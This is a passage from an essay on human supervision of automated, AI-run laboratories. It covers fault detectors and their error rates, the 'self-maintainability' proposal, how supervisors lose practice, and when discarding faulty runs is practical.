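Both rules assume that the person who steps in can help. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions and checks them for errors before the robot moves. Results improved significantly when an expert systems engineer worked with the system, although the engineer still missed some errors, such as omitted stirring commands. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it proceeded on its own. The evaluation covered five experiments on one instrument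 and tested protocol writing rather than fault handling. Still, the results suggest that asking an unskilled supervisor for help can be worse than not asking. As systems improve, a person will probably need more skill to help.

### Laboratories that maintain themselves

Ochiai and colleagues, who described the "care" that people give to automated laboratories, want the laboratories to take over all of it. They call this self-maintainability and compare it to the way a living cell maintains itself. One software module would get the experiment's requirements from the user, another would track samples and supplies with sensors, and a third would control the machines. A central AI model would coordinate the modules.

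In one example, the laboratory drops one of several sample plates and prompts the user to either cancel the experiment or continue with the remaining plates. If the user cancels, the laboratory cleans up and discards the samples. Otherwise, it removes the steps that involved the lost plate and continues.

This is a proposal with no experimental results, and three of its authors are inventors on related patents or patent applications. It aims partly to free users from having to know the laboratory's internal conditions, such as where the tubes are, which most scientists would welcome. But somebody answering the question about the dropped plate may need to know what was on it, whether the remaining plates still make a fair comparison, and whether the spill reached them. The laboratory could supply many of these facts, which would help a user who had no working storage for the run. She would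 still have to judge whether the experiment was worth continuing, though that depends more on knowing the science than on knowing the machine.

### Fewer faults, but harder ones

Suppose that a detector handles nine in ten stopping faults without help. In the earlier example with four supervisors and operations that succeed 99.9% of the time, each supervisor would deal with a fault every 200 days instead of every 20. Most of these would be faults that the software couldn't classify or had failed to repair, so the detector would worsen the irony by leaving her with harder faults and less practice at handling them.

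On the other hand, a good detector gives supervisors some extra practice by raising alarms for faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. False alarms mostly give them practice at confirming that nothing is wrong, and after enough false alarms they may stop looking carefully. Whether supervisors end up with more practice or less depends on the laboratory, but they will probably get less as the software becomes able to handle the newly detected faults too.

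Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system fails applies to these detectors too. *LERa* (2025), a paper on robots that replan after an error, describes a perfectly accurate checker as nearly impossible to build in the real world and tests its method with checkers that are wrong 5% to 15% of the time. A laboratory can add a second detector. If each independently missed 9% of faults, both would miss only 0.8%. But transparent glass could easily cause two cameras to make the same mistake, so a balance under the vial would be a better second detector than another camera.

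Staff can also test the detector with the planted faults they use for drills. If it finds 30 out of 30, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in ten faults of the kinds they planted.

An AI supervisor can also reason badly even when its sensors work. *La Agente Óptima* cites a catalysis campaign in which a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. In that campaign, people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, or 13 minutes on each, while the AI needed about an hour in total. The AI saves most of that time, but those hours also gave people practice in the kind of thinking needed to catch its errors.

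### When to throw the run away

An optimist can reply that supervisors don't need to be good at rescuing runs if the laboratory can easily discard and repeat them. With 20 operations per run and a 99.9% success rate for each, about 2% of runs contain a fault. Repeating all the faulty runs would take about a week of machine time a year. The supervisor would no longer have to decide which samples to keep, one of the parts of a takeover where bench experience helps most. Somebody would still have to repair the machine, but people can learn that by working with it.

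This seems right for many experiments that use cheap materials and are safe to abandon. The enzyme platform could prepare another plate, and the A-Lab could usually weigh out more powder. The same applies to screening thousands of mixtures of common reagents. A laboratory that does only this kind of work may not need an expert on call, provided its detectors are good at finding silent faults.

Discarding faulty runs wastes more work when runs are longer. At the same reliability, a run of 500 operations has a 39% chance of containing a fault, so the laboratory would have to discard more than a third of its work. Repeating a run also doesn't fix a persistent fault, such as a worn pump.

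Faults that depend on the recipe cause a subtler problem. If thick mixtures tend to clog the needle, discarding every clogged run removes thick mixtures from the record, and the best recipe may be among them. The optimiser might avoid them or keep requesting them, depending on how the program treats missing results. Somebody has to notice the pattern and find another way to dispense thick mixtures.

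Discarding a failed run is least practical when the sample is irreplaceable or the process is dangerous. Rerunning an experiment doesn't provide more of a patient's tumour, and it isn't safe to leave a large flask overheating. In their review of laboratories in space, Wang, Deng and colleagues consider experiments with limited samples, where a person may not be able to reach the machine in time. They argue that a recovery should count as successful only if the scientific comparison is still valid afterwards, which is a much stricter test than whether the alarm has cleared.

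Many laboratories will run experiments on both replaceable and irreplaceable samples using the same machine. If supervisors usually discard faulty runs, they will have had little practice at saving one when a fault threatens an irreplaceable sample.
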